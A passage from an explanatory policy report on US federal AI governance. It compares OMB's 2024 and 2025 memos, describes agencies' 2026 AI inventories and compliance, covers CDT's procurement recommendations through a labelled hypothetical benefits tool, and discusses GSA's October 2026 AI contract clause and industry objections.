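| Uses covered | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | One category, high-impact AI |
| Testing before use | Realistic tests; no launch unless they show the expected benefits and controlled risks | Tests and a plan to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, benefits, risks and data | Similar, plus costs and a comparison with existing processes; an official signs to accept the risk |
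| Independent review | Required | Required, as part of the assessment |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Discrimination | Separate tests for gaps between groups | No separate test; agencies assess effects on civil rights and monitor for violations |
| Training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Telling people about adverse decisions | Required | Not listed |
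| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Opting out of AI | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Public input | Agencies must consult affected communities | Agencies must offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Waivers | Two grounds, yearly certification and public summaries | The same |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the Chief AI Officer |

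The end of the notice requirement probably hurt applicants for federal benefits more than any other change. Other laws may still require the agency to notify them of a denial, but M-25-21 does not require it to tell them that AI was involved, and they often cannot see that themselves. The new memo is closer to what CDT wanted in one respect, because every impact assessment must now compare the AI with the agency's existing process, although that is only one of the alternatives an agency might consider.

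OMB also made it easier to take a use out of the high-risk category. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use did not qualify. That decision required a documented risk assessment and had to be reported to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can decide and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB sees the reasons if it asks. Agencies must still publish a summary.

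CDT's Anex-Ries emphasized how much had survived, and took it as a sign that safeguards have support from both parties. That may be right, but the law also limited the administration's choice, since Congress requires agencies to inventory their AI uses and OMB to issue and update guidance. The news site FedScoop also found that agencies' second round of compliance plans differed only slightly from the first.

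### What agencies reported in 2026

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document the safeguards for their high-impact AI or stop using it. OMB's combined inventory for 2025, last updated on April 14, lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies classified 445 of these, about 12%, as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting.

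The total includes both planned and active uses (Sanders and Schneier, *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, 2026). Sanders and Schneier put the growth since the last Biden inventory at 70%, while Government Executive calculates 105% from a 2024 total of 1,757. A 70% rise implies a 2024 total of about 2,120, so the two probably used different versions of that year's list. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that much of the activity is in a few large agencies.

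Agencies' records on safeguards were uneven. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, and had withdrawn or retired four others. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments had posted no update, including Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, and Homeland Security, whose agents use an app to identify people from photographs.

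Hardly any agency used a waiver. FedScoop describes one waiver at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory, where the Chief AI Officer waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

Reclassification was more common. The Energy Department moved two Microsoft Copilot products out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These may well be sensible corrections, since office software is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But an agency does not need a waiver for a use it can call low-risk, so CDT's request for a stated reason beside each classification now looks more important than its request for a strict waiver test. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as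 agencies refine their approach.

In April 2026 CDT published a retrospective by Anex-Ries on the first year of M-25-21. CDT found "progress on paper, but gaps in practice", and blamed shrinking resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressure on agencies. It also found that missing details and unclear risk classifications made it hard to judge how agencies' AI systems actually affected people, which was CDT's main concern. Anex-Ries criticized the late agencies because they had been working on such safeguards since March 2024. In 2024 OMB had declined to commit to budget penalties for agencies that did not comply.

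Veterans Affairs can say in a complete inventory entry that it tested an AI tool that helps doctors review colonoscopies, but neither memo requires the department to publish the impact assessment behind that statement. Patients and outside researchers therefore have no routine way to check how the department tested the tool or how often the tool was wrong.

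## How does CDT want governments to buy AI?

An agency that buys an AI tool may know little more than the public about how the vendor tested it, because the vendor may treat its training data and test results as trade secrets. The agency's best chance to get them is before it signs, while the vendor still wants the contract. CDT therefore treats procurement, from choosing a product to supervising it after the sale, as a safeguard.

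Governments get most of the AI tools they adopt from vendors, according to *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), a study based on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities. Federal agencies awarded more than $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 to companies whose services rely on AI, according to a Stanford index cited in CDT's main report on the subject, *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024).

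### Why ordinary purchasing rules suit AI badly

Purchasing rules mostly assume that an agency can judge a product before it awards the contract, and that the product will then stay much the same. In its 2023 letter on the draft of M-24-10, CDT took a list of AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and set each one beside the purchasing practice it disrupts. The main entries, in shortened form:

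| Risk | Problem for purchasing |
|---|---|
| The training data may not resemble the people or cases the tool will handle | Competition picks a winner before award, but nobody can fully evaluate the tool until it is running |
| Changes during training can alter how the model performs | Formal change procedures need to cover unintended changes as well as planned ones |
| Training data go out of date | Contracts typically last five years, so they have to provide for retraining |
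| AI may need more frequent maintenance | Maintenance competes with new development for money |
| Side effects are hard to predict | It may be unclear who has to pay for them |

The letter credited this table to a forthcoming CDT report, *How to Not Buy Magic*. *Power of the Purse*, which came out the following April, is almost certainly the same report under a new title. It contains nearly the same table and a sentence that the letter had quoted from *How to Not Buy Magic*.

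The letter quoted the forthcoming report as finding that "every [expert] interviewee expressed doubt" that agencies were seriously planning to monitor AI after awarding a contract, but the published chapter on monitoring omits that line. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues interviewed current and former government employees and experts from universities, industry and civil society. They don't give the number of interviewees, so readers can't tell how many people "every" refers to.

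The report's central finding is that agencies depend on vendors to judge the vendors' own products. Federal contract spending keeps growing but the workforce that manages it does not, so too few people have the time or expertise to check an AI company's claims. Federal guidance for some contracts even suggests that contractors propose the measures agencies will use to judge them. Agencies also budget for new technology as if most of the spending will come at the start, but AI needs staff and testing for as long as it runs.

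Two years later, agencies had many of the same difficulties. GAO found that they still struggled to decide how to test AI before and after awarding a contract, and could underestimate costs such as cloud computing, according to a summary in GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) called on agencies to collect lessons from past AI purchases and apply them to new ones.

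CDT's recommendations mostly adapt procedures that purchasing officials already know. It wants the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, to refer to AI risks, although it accepts that agencies could act without this change. It also suggests adding AI measures to a scorecard that a House subcommittee uses to grade how agencies manage technology, because the grades helped push agencies toward cloud computing.

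The report compares two existing approaches to certification. Vendors fill in a form themselves to show that software is accessible to disabled people, while for cloud security they pay an outside assessor to check the product. CDT doubts that any certificate could guarantee responsible AI, but it wants minimum standards for what vendors disclose.

### One purchase, from questionnaire to exit

Suppose a federal agency wants software that predicts whether applicants qualify for an income-based benefit. The agency, tool and figures are invented, but the steps come from CDT's 2023 letter, its report and its April 2024 answers to OMB.

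The agency sends vendors a questionnaire before it invites bids. CDT's suggested topics include error rates, differences in results between groups, the source of the training data, and how the vendor handles complaints. One vendor replies that its tool is 95% accurate.

CDT (2024) wants vendors to report much more than a percentage. They should define exactly what they measured, break the results down by characteristics such as race, gender and disability, and show the input, output and score for every test case, so that officials can see whether the test was relevant. CDT mentions a bias test for language models in which one item is about whether a civil servant was a bureaucrat or a beekeeper at heart.

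The agency then asks for a live demonstration using its own records. It runs 1,000 old applications with known correct answers through the tool, which gets 950 right, just as the vendor said. But 100 of those applicants have disabilities, and the tool gets only 70 of their cases right, compared with 880 of the other 900. If the vendor cannot fix this, CDT would have the agency drop the vendor before awarding the contract, because doing so afterward is much harder. Agencies already have the authority to run such tests, but many don't use it.

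CDT wants agency lawyers to review every contract that involves AI. Many agencies require special approval only when a contract exceeds a set value, such as $1 million, or has a single bidder. The lawyers would look in particular for intellectual property clauses that could stop the agency from testing the tool or explaining its decisions.

CDT also offers sample contract terms that let the vendor use applicants' data only to provide the service. They require the vendor to delete data on request and certify the deletion, report breaches by a set deadline, and hold its subcontractors to the same requirements. The sample wording on bias is weaker than the rest of CDT's advice. A vendor must hand over any bias audit it has done, but a vendor that has done none can win the contract and do the audit afterwards, by a deadline the agency sets. For a tool that affects who gets benefits, it would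 be safer to require the audit before awarding the contract.

In the second year, more applicants have irregular income from several employers, and the tool's error rate rises because the applications no longer resemble its training data, a problem known as drift. Under CDT's approach, the contract would already require regular performance reports and provide for retraining, and the agency would have hired an independent auditor under a separate contract. Without these, the agency might learn about the errors only from appeals.

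By now the tool has contributed to 200 wrongful denials. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues found no consistent practice on whether the agency or the vendor must remedy such harm. CDT wants agencies and vendors to settle this early, but its sample terms have no clause that does so. In its 2024 answers, CDT says vendors should report errors and make reasonable efforts to correct them. That would fix the software, but the 200 people also need their cases reopened and their missed payments restored. The contract should state who does that work and who pays for it.

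Finally, the agency may want to stop using the vendor. Federal contracts usually let the government decide whether to extend them, so in theory the agency can decline. Ending a contract early is riskier because the vendor may sue and the service may be interrupted. Agencies usually send several warnings first, and CDT expects many agencies to put up with poor performance instead of ending the contract. It recommends writing clear performance standards into the contract. In this example, they might include a maximum error rate for disabled applicants as well as one for all applicants.

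CDT offers less advice on switching vendors. When OMB asked how agencies could avoid becoming locked in to one company, CDT wrote mainly about attracting smaller bidders. It advised agencies not to specify a model of a certain size if a smaller one would work, and to stop routinely awarding contracts to the lowest qualified bidder.

### What OMB's purchasing memos adopted

OMB asked for comments on buying AI in March 2024, the day after it issued M-24-10, and responded that autumn with a separate procurement memorandum, M-24-18. The memo required agencies to write the minimum practices into contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, get enough documentation from vendors to follow those practices, and keep monitoring performance after awarding a contract. It also covered competition, the government's rights to its data, and ways to avoid dependence on one vendor.

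M-24-18 hardly had time to work. It applied to solicitations issued from late March 2025, and OMB replaced it with M-25-22 on April 3.

The new memo kept much of what CDT wanted. It told agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract where feasible, to monitor them afterwards, and to stop vendors from using nonpublic government data to train commercial AI without explicit consent. It also kept protections against vendor lock-in, including terms on moving data and models to another supplier. OMB dropped M-24-18's separate instructions for buying biometric systems and generative AI, and added a preference for American AI. Neither memo required vendors to supply the case-by-case test results that CDT had requested.

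### State and local buyers

CDT adapted the sample contract terms in its federal advice from its 2023 guidance for schools buying mental health technology.

Local governments have also organized themselves through the GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023. The coalition shares templates, including a fact sheet for vendors to complete and standard contract language. In its own 2024 response to OMB, Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh institute, urged federal agencies to design purchasing tools that state and local officials could adapt. Officials it had interviewed wanted federal guidance specific to public purchasing.

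In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) analyzed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They report that state and local contracts overwhelmingly lack provisions for transparency, fairness and accountability.

Better templates will not reach every purchase either, because cities often acquire AI without a formal competition. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* raises this as a problem for procurement reform in general. If a city issues no request for proposals, vendors never receive the questionnaire that would go out with it. CDT's proposal for legal review of every AI contract would catch some of these purchases, because it applies regardless of price, but a city would need lawyers who know what to look for.

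### The federal contract clause of October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) can change many federal contracts at once because it negotiates standing contracts that other agencies buy from. It proposed an AI clause for these contracts on March 6, 2026, and at first gave companies two weeks to comment, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). After industry objected, GSA issued a revised draft in June and a final text in late September.

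The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It covers purchases of large language models and of products in which they are an important feature, such as chatbots and AI agents, when these handle government data. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), describe its main requirements:

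- A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- It has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety limits or makes the model less truthful.
- Subcontractors that handle government data must accept the relevant duties too.
- The government may run its own automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time.
- If the government ends an order because the contractor failed, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25% of that order.

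Several of these terms resemble CDT's 2024 advice on monitoring and subcontractors. CDT objected mainly to GSA's June draft barring contractors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in language models. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". In a joint letter, CDT, EPIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, named the ban in GSA's draft as one of their key concerns.

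GSA removed most of that language. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still ask for documents and testing methods connected to the principles and test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supported testing for bias but did not know what that phrase meant, and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors over content they disliked (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

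CDT's Anex-Ries called the final clause a "significant improvement" that would do much less harm than the earlier drafts. He also told Will that an administration with a political agenda could interpret the accuracy requirement broadly and use it to pressure a vendor. This is a problem for CDT's whole approach, since whoever is in office can use government purchasing for their own aims. For example, an agency that can demand test results to check for discrimination could also use them to look for opinions it dislikes.

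### What vendors objected to

Many of the vendors' objections were to duties they thought they could not carry out. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the June draft would have extended requirements to a model's developers and operators even if they had no part in the main contract. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may be unable to make that firm accept federal terms. Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the data, not the model's author, and GSA largely adopted this position.

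Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major concerns about the June draft, including that it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The final text exempts open-source components and fully open models from having to meet the foreign-control requirements through subcontracts, but it does not exempt models whose developers publish only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

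Cost was also an issue. The June draft had already limited contractors' liability for decommissioning and let them withhold trade secrets from their documentation, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, saw many improvements in the final version but still thought parts of it could discourage companies from selling to the government.

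That concern is reasonable, especially for small firms, which have fewer sales to cover the cost of lawyers, audits and separate data controls. CDT warned OMB that unnecessary requirements could keep small companies out. Its own list of tests, reports and audits would also cost vendors money, and CDT has not estimated how much. Vendors would presumably pass some of that cost on to agencies through higher prices. The full list is probably excessive for a tool that summarizes news articles. For the invented eligibility tool, a few weeks of testing would be a small burden compared with 200 wrongful denials and the appeals that follow.

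The GSA clause might not cover that tool. If the tool scored applicants with an ordinary statistical model and contained no language model, the agency would have to negotiate its own terms on reporting errors and suspending use.
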